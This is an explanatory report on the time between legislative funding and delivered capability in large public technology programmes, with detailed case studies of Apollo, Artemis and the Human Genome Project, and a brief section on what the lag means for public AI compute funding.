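# How long large public technology programmes take to deliver results

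## What is timed and how the lag is measured

In a large public technology programme, a government pays to develop or build a technology on a scale that its ordinary research budgets do not cover. Examples include the Apollo Moon landings, the Human Genome Project and the American subsidies for chip factories under the CHIPS Act. Legislators usually approve the money years before anyone can use the result. Published estimates of this lag differ a great deal, partly because they use different start and end points. The start may be a president's speech or the first contract, and the end may be the first working machine or the last.

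### From announcement to use

A programme usually becomes public when a president or minister announces a goal and often a sum, but the announcement releases no money. In the United States, Congress then normally passes two kinds of law. An authorisation permits the programme and may recommend an amount, often in the phrase "authorized to be appropriated", but it provides no funding by itself (Saturno, 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). The money comes from an appropriation, which lets an agency commit a stated sum. A newspaper that reports the authorised figure as money already available therefore gives the wrong date for the funding and possibly the wrong amount.

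Congress sometimes appropriates money for a programme it never authorised, and some authorising laws supply money directly. The timing is therefore based on the law that supplies the money, whatever its title.

Once it has an appropriation, an agency can take on an obligation, a binding commitment such as a signed contract or grant. An outlay is the payment that follows. For a grant, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the outlay occurs when the agency deposits the funds in the recipient's account. Congress can also cancel appropriated money before it is paid out, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025, according to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026).

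The spend-out rate is the share of an appropriation that the government pays out in each year after the vote. For the whole federal budget proposed for 2027, the White House puts the first-year rate at 78 percent. Benefits such as Social Security, which the government mostly pays in the same year, raise that figure. For big construction and procurement projects, however, the agency generally needs enough money at the start to pay for a useful segment of the work, and then it pays contractors over several years. A low first-year rate is therefore normal for a large technology programme and is weak evidence of mismanagement. The European Union decides on commitments and payments separately, and the European Commission's *The standard annual budget procedure* describes the unpaid balance between the two as a natural result of funding projects that run for years.

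Britain has no exact counterpart to a large one-off appropriation. Spending plans there take full legal effect only when a Supply and Appropriation Act receives Royal Assent, and departments cannot carry unused authority past the financial years that the Act covers, according to HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026). A long British programme is therefore funded through a series of votes, and the closest match to the American date is the date of the first Act that contains substantial money for the programme.

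None of these steps gives a user anything. First capability is the date when the intended users can first use what the government promised them. Full capability is the date when the programme reaches the promised scale or performance. Both resemble terms that the American military uses. In DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, a weapon system has initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it, and full operational capability when all of them do. The borderline takes judgement. The KC-46A tanker programme declared initial capability in October 2024 while a related milestone, having the required assets available, was still outstanding, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) notes. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.)

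### Three clocks

In an invented example, a government wants radar satellites that warn river towns of floods. University engineers start work on the radar in January 2012. The president announces the programme in January 2018, and Congress authorises it in January 2019 and appropriates $2 billion in January 2020. The agency signs the main contract in April 2021 and first pays the builder in July 2021. Flood forecasters get usable data from the first two of eight satellites in January 2026, and all eight are working by January 2029.

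| Start of the clock | Years to first capability | Years to full capability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers start on the radar (January 2012) | 14 | 17 |
| Announcement (January 2018) | 8 | 11 |
| Authorisation (January 2019) | 7 | 10 |
| Appropriation (January 2020) | 6 | 9 |
| Main contract (April 2021) | 4.75 | 7.75 |
| First payment to the builder (July 2021) | 4.5 | 7.5 |

A minister defending this programme could say it took four and a half years, a critic could say it took seventeen, and both would be using correct dates.

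Spending does not show when a programme delivers results. An agency could pay out 1 percent of the budget for a $2 billion programme in 2020, nearly all of it on salaries, and 70 percent by the end of 2025, while forecasters still had no usable data from it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) similarly criticises American defence programmes, where officials often judge success by money spent rather than capability delivered.

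From here on the default measure is the appropriation lag, the time from the first large appropriation becoming law to first capability. For the flood satellites it is six years. The lag starts with the law because its date is public and exact, and because the vote is the decision whose results are being timed. Deciding which appropriation counts as "large" takes some judgement, since legislators often fund a small study first. The date of the law also matters more than the fiscal year it covers, because appropriations are often late. Since 1977 Congress has passed all its regular appropriations bills by the 1 October start of the fiscal year only three times, the White House reports. Stopgap laws typically repeat the previous year's amounts, so they may provide nothing for a new programme.

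This report gives two other dates beside each appropriation lag. The first is the programme's announcement, and counting from it includes the time spent on politics. The second is the start of precursor work, meaning research, engineering or construction that the programme relied on and that began before its large appropriation. Without this date, a programme that inherited a nearly finished design looks faster than one that started from scratch. The precursor date is always less exact than the announcement and appropriation dates because precursors have no natural beginning. The flood radar, for example, also depends on radar research from the 1930s.

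Official statistics often use yet another start, so they don't measure the lag from appropriation. For most major weapon programmes, GAO counts from the formal start of development, but a few have a separate, earlier programme start. For fast-track programmes, the start is generally the day an official signed a memorandum, or the day of the first obligation for those dating from before the end of 2019.

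### The parts of a lag

An appropriation lag divides into stages. In the flood programme, the agency spends six months setting up an office, nine months choosing contractors, and 57 months building until the first satellites are in use, a total of six years. Reaching full output takes another three years, for nine years in all. The stages add up exactly because each begins on the day the previous one ends. The division also shows where time can be saved. A quicker competition for the contract, for example, could bring first capability forward by nine months at most.

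People work on the tasks inside a stage side by side, so the stage takes less time than the tasks' durations added together. Building the first satellites takes 48 months, the ground station 30 and the forecasting software 24. Launch and checks take another nine months and can start only when everything else is ready. The four tasks total 111 months, but the stage lasts 57, made up of 48 for the satellites and nine for launch and checks. Halving the time for the ground station would not shorten the stage. Each month cut from building the satellites would shorten it by a month until they took 30 months, after which the ground station would take longer than the satellites.

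Whole stages can also overlap. An agency can draft its call for bids while Congress is still debating the money, and GAO found that design, testing and production cycles often overlap at leading companies. But builders who start from an unfinished design may have to redo what they have built. The US Navy took this risk when it ordered six Constellation frigates before completing their basic design.

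### Counting only the finished projects

Unfinished-case bias is the error of averaging only completed projects. If ten hypothetical projects received their appropriations on the same day, an average calculated this way eight years later would leave out any that were cancelled or still under way.

| State after eight years | Projects | Years since appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached first capability | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 at first capability |
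| Still under way | 3 | 8 each, and counting |
| Cancelled | 2 | 4.5 and 6.5 at cancellation |

The five finished projects took five years on average, but the three still under way have each already taken eight. Even if all three delivered immediately, the average for the eight projects would be 49/8, or about 6.1 years. If they instead deliver after 9, 11 and 13 years, the average will be 7.25 years, and averaging only the finished projects at year eight will have understated the lag by more than two years.

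The two cancelled projects have no delivery date, so an average delivery time can't include them. The share of projects that had delivered by a given year covers all ten. Three of the ten had delivered by year five, and half had by year seven. These shares are more useful than an average to a legislator deciding whether to fund an eleventh project.

Projects that are unfinished when a study ends can be handled with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians usually use for patients who are still alive at the end of a study. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* notes that the method is also used outside medicine. Each time a project finishes, the analyst works out what share of the projects still running did not finish, and then multiplies these shares together. A project that is incomplete after eight years counts in the calculation up to year eight but not afterwards. In *Pitfalls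 in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases, with settings that leave about 31 percent incomplete on average. The true median time was 25. Dropping the incomplete cases gave an estimate of 22.1, and Kaplan–Meier gave 25.1.

Cancelled projects need to be handled separately from unfinished ones because they will not deliver. If an analyst treats the two cancelled projects above as unfinished, the method gives a 57 percent chance of delivery by year seven, but the actual share was 50 percent. The error was much larger in a stem-cell transplant study cited by Alligon and colleagues, where the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5 percent when researchers treated deaths as incomplete records and 31.6 percent when they treated death as an event that rules out relapse.

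Portfolios contain many unfinished projects. *The Expediting Effect of Monitoring on Infrastructural Works* (2021) covers 5,559 public works projects that Tuscan municipalities began between 2011 and 2017, and 22 percent of them were still incomplete when the data ended. In GAO's weapons portfolio, 43 programmes that had reached initial capability took 132 months on average, and 17 that had not yet done so were scheduled to take 149. GAO calls the difference minimal, but it also expects further delays to the unfinished programmes. Another 15 programmes had reported no date or had a classified one. Three programmes were ending or facing termination after more than five, seven and 13 years of development.

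An average taken from a list of the programmes active on a particular day can overstate the lag, since the quickest may have finished and left the list before anyone drew it up. Forecasts have a related problem. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) points out that scorers can only observe events that have already happened. A check on official schedules that covered only delivered programmes would therefore include too many that delivered early.

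### Famous successes

Programmes become famous mostly because they worked, so an average of Apollo and a few others like it has selection bias even if every date is correct. Of the ten projects above, the one people remember might well be the one that took three years.

A reference class is a group of similar past projects whose results a forecaster uses to predict the result of a new one. The forecaster must choose the projects by a rule that could have been applied before the outcomes were known, such as including every project that one law funded or every project above a certain cost at one agency. A narrow class may hold only four or five projects, while a broad one may group projects as different as satellites and sewage works. Single histories are still useful because they show in detail which stages took the time. A famous fast programme is good evidence of how fast a government can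 go under favourable conditions, but poor evidence of what will usually happen.

### What firms would have built anyway

A lag measures how long after a vote something arrived, but not what the vote caused. Suppose a state's flood warning service started in January 2026, six years after the vote to fund it. If a private company had been planning the same service for January 2028, the state's contribution would be two years of earlier warnings. If the company would have been ready by January 2026, the state would have contributed nothing to the timing, but the appropriation lag would still be six years.

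The gain in time is the date when the capability would have arrived without the money, minus the date when it did arrive. Analysts can't observe the first date, so they estimate it from comparable firms or countries that received no money, or from plans the recipient made before the vote. The gain can be negative, for instance if companies delay construction while they wait to hear about a grant.

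When a government subsidises a factory that a company has already started, first capability comes soon after the appropriation and the programme looks quick. Some of the shortest lags may therefore belong to programmes in which public money changed the least. Precursor work that began before the law passed is a warning sign. If the recipient had already bought the land and hired the builders, the short lag reflects the company's schedule more than the state's.

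### Why the length matters for AI

Governments now spend public money on AI safety research and on compute, the processing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. GAO warns that weapon programmes with an expected wait of more than 12 years risk becoming obsolete before they reach the field, because commercial technology moves in cycles of months. AI moves at least as fast. With a six-year lag, money voted in December 2026 would first be useful to researchers in December 2032. A government facing that lag will almost certainly be late if it waits for clear proof of need, so it has good reason to vote early or to rent existing capacity. With a one-year lag, the same money would first be useful in December 2027, and the government could wait to see which chips and safety problems turn out to matter.

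## Apollo, 1961 to 1969

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for landing an astronaut on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, eight years after the speech and nearly eight years after Congress approved the money. People who cite Apollo as proof of what a government can do usually say it took eight years, which leaves out the work engineers had begun on the engines and rockets several years before the speech. A later American programme to return to the Moon has already taken much longer.

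### From the request to the landing

Kennedy ordered a review of the space programme on 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union put the first human in orbit. Vice President Lyndon Johnson replied on 28 April in a memorandum, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Exploring the Unknown*, naming a lunar landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project where the United States could win. In a speech published by NASA, the American civilian space agency, Kennedy put the cost at $531 million in fiscal 1962 and a further seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years.

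Congress authorised $1,784.3 million for NASA on 21 July, according to the JFK Library, and Kennedy signed the appropriation on 17 August. The appropriation was part of a general law that also funded "sundry independent executive bureaus", according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5* lists NASA's share as $1,671.75 million, which was about $113 million less than Congress had authorised but about 50% more than the government had requested in January.

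NASA hired North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft in November 1961 and Grumman to build the lander in November 1962. The Saturn V, the rocket that carried them, first flew on 9 November 1967. Astronauts first flew an Apollo spacecraft in October 1968, on Apollo 7, and Apollo 8 took a crew around the Moon that December. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit in March 1969, and in May Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the touchdown.

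The appropriation lag was seven years and 11 months, or 95 months. NASA spent about 15 of them choosing a method and its main contractors, 60 building and testing until the first Saturn V flew, and 20 on further flights, ending with the first landing. Because Kennedy had promised one landing and a safe return, Apollo reached first and full capability at the same time, when the crew splashed down on 24 July 1969. Five more crews landed on the Moon by December 1972.

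Apollo met its public deadline, but the landing came two or three years later than the date in Johnson's memorandum.

### When the money came

The best yearly cost figures for Apollo come from Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, Dreier (2019) rebuilt them from NASA's annual budget submissions, which report what the agency obligated two years earlier. He warns against an older table on a NASA history website, headed "Apollo Program Budget Appropriations", which in fact mixes requests with obligations. The table also leaves out buildings and salaries, and shows nothing for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although it first flew in 1961.

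NASA's older histories agree with Dreier on the later years. American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*, a copy of one such history, gives $2,025 million for fiscal 1969, the same as Dreier's direct costs. But it gives $160 million for 1962, against Dreier's $485 million, and repeats the 1963 totals for 1964. An analyst who relied on it would conclude that Apollo started far more slowly than it did.

The spending columns below come from Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960–1973* and show obligations in the dollars of the time. The last column of figures comes from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, a series that begins in 1962. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the landing fell in the first month of fiscal 1970.

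| Fiscal year | Apollo, with buildings and staff ($ million) | Apollo plus Gemini and robotic probes ($ million) | NASA's share of federal outlays (%) | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 69 | – | First test firings of the Saturn I's engine cluster |
| 1961 | 305 | 358 | – | Kennedy's request |
| 1962 | 870 | 972 | 1.2 | First Saturn I flight |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 2,216 | 2.3 | Choice of route; lander contract |
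| 1964 | 3,173 | 3,581 | 3.5 | Decision to test all stages together |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 3,761 | 4.3 | First crewed Gemini flight |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 3,805 | 4.4 | First flight of the Saturn IB |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 3,646 | 3.4 | Apollo 1 fire |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 3,098 | 2.7 | First Saturn V flight |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 2,457 | 2.3 | Apollo 7 to Apollo 10 |
| 1970 | 1,934 | 1,934 | 1.9 | First landing |

Spending on the lunar effort peaked in fiscal 1966, three years before the landing. This total includes the robotic probes and Gemini, a series of two-person flights in Earth orbit on which astronauts practised docking and spacewalks. Spending on Apollo alone peaked a year later, slightly above its 1966 level. By June 1966, more than two years before the first Apollo crew flew, NASA had committed half of the $25.8 billion that Apollo would eventually cost.

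Funding for different parts of Apollo peaked at different times. Obligations for new buildings peaked at $638 million in fiscal 1964, because NASA needed launch pads, test stands and a control centre before it could use the rockets. Funding for the Saturn V peaked at $1,135 million in 1966, and for the lander at $539 million in 1967. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues from this pattern that when a space project lacks money early, hard problems stay unsolved and the total cost rises. The Society lobbies for NASA's budget, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers can check the figures against NASA's documents.

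Published figures for NASA's share of the federal budget vary. A NASA history reproduced in American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 percent for 1965, a percentage point above the official outlay figure. Both figures cover all of NASA, and Apollo alone took 2.2 percent of federal outlays in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

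Congress supported the programme even as its cost grew. In May 1962 the House voted 343 to 0 for NASA's next authorisation, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. For fiscal 1964, NASA received $5.1 billion of the $5.7 billion it requested. Even so, over fiscal 1963 to 1967 the agency's obligations exceeded the level the White House had approved in March 1961 by a total of about $18 billion, at least twice Kennedy's estimate of the extra cost. The comparison is rough, since NASA's budget would have grown somewhat without Apollo and Kennedy's figure also covered other space projects.

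### Work that began before 1961

Five F-1 engines powered the Saturn V's first stage, and Rocketdyne had been working on them since the 1950s. The Air Force asked for a very large engine in 1955. NASA later took over the project and gave Rocketdyne a development contract in January 1959. By April 1961, a month before Kennedy's speech, a prototype thrust chamber had produced more than 1.5 million pounds of thrust on a test stand.

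The head start mattered because the F-1 engine was hard to finish. Combustion could oscillate violently enough to wreck the engine within a fraction of a second, and this destroyed one engine in June 1962. Engineers spent about three years redesigning the plate that sprays fuel into the chamber, sometimes setting off small bombs inside a running engine to test whether combustion would steady again. NASA declared the engine fit for crewed flight in September 1966, seven years and eight months after the contract.

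If Rocketdyne had started in August 1961 and worked at the same pace, the engine would have been ready in about April 1969. The first Saturn V could hardly have flown before then, and the landing would have missed Kennedy's deadline. This estimate probably overstates the delay, since Rocketdyne would have had more money and urgency from the start than it had in 1959.

The first Saturn rocket also predates the speech. In August 1958 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, ordered an Army team under Wernher von Braun to build a large booster from a cluster of smaller engines. Workers finished assembling the first one for flight in January 1961, and it flew on 27 October, ten weeks after the appropriation. That flight is a poor guide to Apollo's speed, because the Saturn I had about a fifth of the thrust of the Saturn V, which NASA did not approve until January 1962. Dreier's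 figures for fiscal 1961 include $143 million for the Saturn I and $0.6 million for the Saturn V. In all, NASA had committed about $232 million to Saturn rockets and their engines by the end of June 1961.

On 1 July 1960 the Army transferred von Braun's rocket team at Huntsville, Alabama, to NASA, and the staff of NASA's new Marshall centre grew from 370 in June to 5,367 in December, according to NASA (2023). *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) reports that NASA's workforce tripled, from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 by 1964. That increase includes about 5,000 Huntsville staff who already built rockets for the Army. Counted from June 1961, after the transfer, the workforce doubled in six years, from 17,471 to 35,860.

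NASA had considered crewed lunar landings in 1959 and paid for early studies in 1960, so it could answer within days when Kennedy asked in April 1961 which space projects gave the United States a chance of beating the Soviet Union.

| Start of the clock | Years to the landing |
|---|---|
| Air Force asks for a very large engine (1955) | about 14 |
| Order to develop the Saturn I (August 1958) | 10.9 |
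| NASA's contract for the F-1 (January 1959) | 10.5 |
| Kennedy's speech (May 1961) | 8.2 |
| Appropriation (August 1961) | 7.9 |
| Contract for the main spacecraft (November 1961) | 7.6 |

Apollo took eight years, but its engine was already in development when it began. For a new programme without one, ten or eleven years is a fairer comparison. Counting from the start of work on the engine gives fourteen years, which is too many because little money went into it before 1959.

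### Decisions that set the pace

When Congress funded Apollo, NASA had not decided how to reach the Moon. One plan was to launch a single spacecraft on a giant rocket called Nova and land all of it on the Moon. Von Braun's centre preferred to launch the parts on two Saturn Vs and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, pressed for lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a small lander takes two astronauts down and back up. The lander does not have to carry the heat shield or the fuel for the journey home, so everything fits on one Saturn V. The plan was risky because the two craft had to find each other and dock a quarter of a million miles from help, and in 1961 nobody had done this even in Earth orbit.

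On 11 July 1962, almost 14 months after Kennedy's speech, NASA announced that it had chosen lunar-orbit rendezvous. Other work had continued during the debate. Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft* records that nine days earlier NASA had awarded contracts worth about $289 million for more F-1 engines and for the J-2 engines of the upper stages, which it would need under any plan. Work on the lander, however, could not start until the route was settled. In fiscal 1963 NASA obligated $269 million for the main spacecraft and $13 million for the lander. The lander lagged for the rest of the programme and did not carry a crew until March 1969. The choice was almost certainly worth a year of argument, because it saved NASA from developing Nova, a larger rocket than the Saturn V.

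George Mueller, who took charge of crewed flight in 1963, made the second decision that November. Von Braun's team normally flew a new rocket's first stage with dummy stages on top, then added live ones flight by flight. On the Saturn I this had taken 27 months and five launches to reach a flight with a working second stage. Mueller ordered the team to fly the first Saturn V with every stage live, and the flight succeeded. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook hard, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA traced the faults and put a crew on the third Saturn V, for Apollo 8. Apollo 11 used the sixth. Under the old method, NASA might still have been testing upper stages on that flight.

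On 27 January 1967 a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, the crew of what became known as Apollo 1. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA and North American fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air for launch. Grissom's crew was due to fly in February 1967, but the first Apollo crew did not fly until almost 20 months after that.

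The landing probably slipped by much less than 20 months. The Saturn V's second stage and the lander were late for reasons unrelated to the main spacecraft, and engineers kept working on both while others rebuilt the spacecraft. In August 1968 the lander was still not ready, so NASA planned to send Apollo 8 around the Moon without one to test navigation and communications in the meantime.

### Constellation, the Space Launch System and Artemis

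President George W. Bush proposed a return to the Moon in January 2004, with a landing by 2020. NASA's programme, Constellation, was to include two new rockets, a capsule called Orion and a lander. In 2009 an independent committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine concluded that the programme could not succeed on its planned budget, and in 2010 President Obama proposed ending it. Congress kept Orion and ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, with a target date of the end of 2016. The rocket first flew, without a crew, in November 2022.

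The destination also changed. Under President Obama, NASA planned to send astronauts to an asteroid, but in December 2017 President Trump directed it back to the Moon. In 2019 his administration named the programme Artemis and brought the landing forward from 2028 to 2024. NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, expected the landing to slip by several years in *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021), and projected spending of $93 billion on Artemis from fiscal 2012 to 2025. It estimated that each of the first four launches of SLS and Orion would cost $4.1 billion. NASA had no complete estimate of the programme's total cost.

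In April 2026 Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to go there since 1972. Two months earlier NASA had changed the next mission, Artemis III, from a landing to a test in Earth orbit, where Orion is to dock with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. It also sidelined Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit, in favour of a base on the surface. In September NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told staff that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario", according to Sauers's *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (2026). A month later officials still expected a launch in mid-2027, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA plans to land in 2028. It will not choose between the two landers until tests show which is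 better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

Artemis has no clear starting date, because Congress was already paying for its rocket and capsule when the programme got its name. The closest equivalent to Kennedy's appropriation is the April 2011 law that set aside $1.8 billion for a heavy rocket and $1.2 billion for the Orion capsule.

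| | Apollo | SLS, Orion and Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| First large appropriation | August 1961 | April 2011 |
| First lander contract | November 1962 | April 2021 |
| First crew around the Moon | December 1968 (7.4 years) | April 2026 (15 years) |
| Landing | July 1969 (7.9 years) | Planned for 2028 (about 17 years) |

Counting from 2011 understates how long Artemis has taken, since NASA hired Lockheed Martin to build the Orion capsule in 2006. Counting from Trump's directive in 2017 gives about 10 or 11 years to a landing in 2028, but this leaves out earlier work on the rocket and capsule, much as Apollo's eight-year figure leaves out earlier work on the F-1 engine.

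### Money, priority and readiness

Apollo and its related programmes cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing, and Dreier projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis from 2017 to a landing in 2028. Apollo's annual funding grew tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion, whereas NASA has spent an average of about $6 billion a year on Artemis since 2017. A development programme has the most work to do in its middle years, so if its budget stays flat, managers have to postpone some of that work.

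NASA postponed the Artemis lander, signing its first contract for one in 2021, ten years after Congress began funding the rocket (SLS) and capsule. For fiscal 2021, the agency asked for about $3.4 billion for landers and received $850 million. In Apollo, the lander contract came 15 months after the appropriation, and the lander was still among the last things to be ready. The order of funding explains much of why Artemis can already send a crew around the Moon but cannot land one. Spending more on SLS after 2011 would not have fixed this by itself.

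Priority is harder to measure than money. Kennedy told Congress that if the country meant to go only half way, "it would be better not to go at all". The goal and the deadline survived his death and two changes of president. The later effort has had several destinations, and each change made some finished work less useful. NASA also has fewer people to do the work. Dreier reports that about one in five employees left in 2025, leaving around 14,000, the agency's smallest workforce since before Kennedy's speech.

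The later programme should have had a technical head start, because NASA already knew that a landing was possible. SLS also uses engines and boosters from the Space Shuttle, which the agency expected to save time and money. But a 2023 audit of the booster and engine contracts by NASA's inspector general found cost increases of about $6 billion and delays of more than six years. Adapting the old parts and combining them with new ones had proved much harder than NASA assumed. Apollo's F-1 engine was unfinished in 1961, but its makers were designing it for a very large rocket, while the finished Shuttle parts had been made for a different vehicle. Earlier technical work is therefore a poor predictor of speed unless it closely fits the new design.

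Large sums are not enough to produce results either. The Congressional Research Service compared Apollo with American energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Apollo's funding averaged about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as did energy research funding in its peak years from 1975 to 1980. The Service used the older cost figure for Apollo, about a quarter lower than Dreier's, so the funding was less equal than these averages suggest. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and private buyers had to want the results, whereas NASA had one goal and was its own customer.

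Apollo had a larger and earlier budget, a fixed goal, a feared rival and a greater tolerance for risk, and Artemis has had less of each, so comparing the two programmes cannot show how much each factor contributed to Apollo's speed. Nor can it show how much sooner Artemis would have landed with three times the money and the same changes of plan. The goals differ too, since NASA now wants a lasting base and landers that private companies can also sell to others. Kennedy picked the Moon partly because his advisers thought the United States could get there first, so Apollo's speed partly reflects a careful choice of target.

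A comparison limited to Apollo and Artemis also leaves out the programmes that failed. The Soviet Union approved its own crewed landing in 1964, driven by the same rivalry. Its giant N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and Soviet leaders halted the project in 1974. Governments have started at least four programmes to land people on the Moon. Apollo succeeded in about eight years, the Soviet programme and Constellation ended without a landing, and Artemis is still under way. Four programmes are too few to support a forecast, and they overlap, since Artemis inherited the Orion spacecraft from Constellation.

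## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA and publish them for any researcher to use. It was international, but most of the money came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the US Department of Energy (DOE), which had long studied how radiation damages genes. The agencies date the project from October 1990 to April 2003, which gives the usual figure of 13 years. However, Congress first funded it in December 1987, and researchers could look up most of the sequence by mid-2000. Nobody published a human genome without gaps until 2022.

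### How the project got its money

DOE officials Charles DeLisi and David Smith began planning a genome initiative in December 1985, and DOE announced it the next year. To start work, DeLisi moved $4.5 million from elsewhere in the fiscal 1987 budget, according to Cook-Deegan's history *The Human Genome Project*.

Many biologists disliked the idea. At a meeting in June 1986 Walter Gilbert, co-inventor of one of the first sequencing methods, put the cost at about $3 billion, or a dollar a base. The geneticist David Botstein warned that researchers would become "indentured" to sequencing, and the audience applauded. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, then set up a committee that included sceptics. The committee won them over by changing the plan. Laboratories would first map the chromosomes, study smaller genomes and improve the machines, and would sequence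 human DNA in bulk only when the cost had fallen. The long preparatory phase was therefore partly a way to win biologists' support.

Congress funded genome research before the committee reported. In 1987 the House voted $30 million for research at NIH and the Senate $6 million. They settled on $18 million, and President Reagan signed the law in December. General budget cuts reduced this to $17.2 million, and NIH staff thought about $5 million of that came out of existing programmes. DOE received $10.7 million. In early 1988 the committee recommended spending $200 million a year.

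The first $27.9 million was only a seventh of that sum, so it is debatable whether it counts as a large appropriation. But *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the first joint plan by NIH and DOE, says that Congress launched the project with this money. December 1987 is the better start for the appropriation lag because that is when Congress made the decision. For a sum nearer to the planned scale, the start would be November 1990, when the fiscal 1991 appropriations became law. The official start, 1 October 1990, is the day NIH and DOE put their plan into effect.

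### Funding by year

The DOE figures below, and NIH's for 1988 and 1989, come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. NIH's later figures come from the *Funding History* of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran its share of the project. Fiscal years by then ran from October to September, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | DOE ($ million) | NIH ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
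|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 28 |
| 1989 | 18.5 | 28.2 | 46.7 | 75 |
| 1990 | 27.2 | 59.5 | 86.7 | 161 |
| 1991 | 47.4 | 87.4 | 134.8 | 296 |
| 1992 | 59.4 | 104.8 | 164.2 | 460 |
| 1993 | 63.0 | 106.1 | 169.1 | 629 |
| 1994 | 63.3 | 107.6 | 170.9 | 800 |
| 1995 | 68.7 | 113.9 | 182.6 | 983 |
| 1996 | 73.9 | 127.5 | 201.4 | 1,184 |
| 1997 | 77.9 | 145.2 | 223.1 | 1,407 |
| 1998 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257.0 | 1,664 |
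| 1999 | 89.9 | 226.7 | 316.6 | 1,981 |
| 2000 | 88.9 | 271.0 | 359.9 | 2,341 |
| 2001 | 86.4 | 308.3 | 394.7 | 2,736 |
| 2002 | 90.1 | 345.2 | 435.3 | 3,171 |
| 2003 | 64.2 | 372.8 | 437.0 | 3,608 |

DOE's page gives a higher total of $3.8 billion. Its NIH column for fiscal years 1994 to 1998 includes about $192 million for research in NHGRI's own laboratories, spending that NHGRI lists separately from the project.

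The planners had assumed that funding would quickly reach $200 million a year, but it did not do so until fiscal 1996. From fiscal 1991 to 1995 the agencies received $822 million, at least $178 million less than the plan required. Spending then rose every year until the project ended, whereas Apollo's peaked three years before the landing. By September 1998 the agencies had spent 46 percent of the eventual total but had sequenced only a small part of the human genome.

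### Why most of the sequence came at the end

The machines of the time could read only several hundred bases at a time, so to sequence a chromosome, a laboratory had to cut it into pieces, copy the pieces, read them and put them back in order. A map of landmarks along the chromosome showed where each piece belonged. Researchers made genetic maps by tracking how often two landmarks passed together from parent to child, since landmarks close together rarely separate. They made physical maps by measuring the distance between landmarks in bases.

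The genetic map was ready in September 1994, with about 3,000 landmarks, twice the upper limit of the plan's target. The physical map took longer. In 1990 the agencies aimed for about 30,000 landmarks by 1995, one every 100,000 bases. They had 52,000 by October 1998.

Cost was the other obstacle. In 1990 routine sequencing cost a laboratory $2 to $5 per finished (accuracy-checked) base. At that price the human sequence alone would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, two to five times the budget for the whole project. One person with one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 bases a day, so the genome would have taken more than 4,000 years of machine time. NIH and DOE therefore ruled out anything larger than a pilot until the cost fell to well below 50 cents a base. Meanwhile they paid for robots to prepare samples and for research on new techniques. One of these techniques ran DNA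 through hair-thin capillaries instead of slabs of gel, and machines that used it reached the big sequencing centres in the late 1990s.

The pilots began in April 1996 at six American centres, with $60 million over three years. BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported that the centres expected to sequence about 3 percent of human DNA in the first two years, and that the whole genome was due by 2005. In March 1999 the project's leaders declared the pilots a success and started full-scale sequencing. According to MIT News, NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories. The other two main producers were a DOE institute and the Sanger Centre in England, which was funded by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity.

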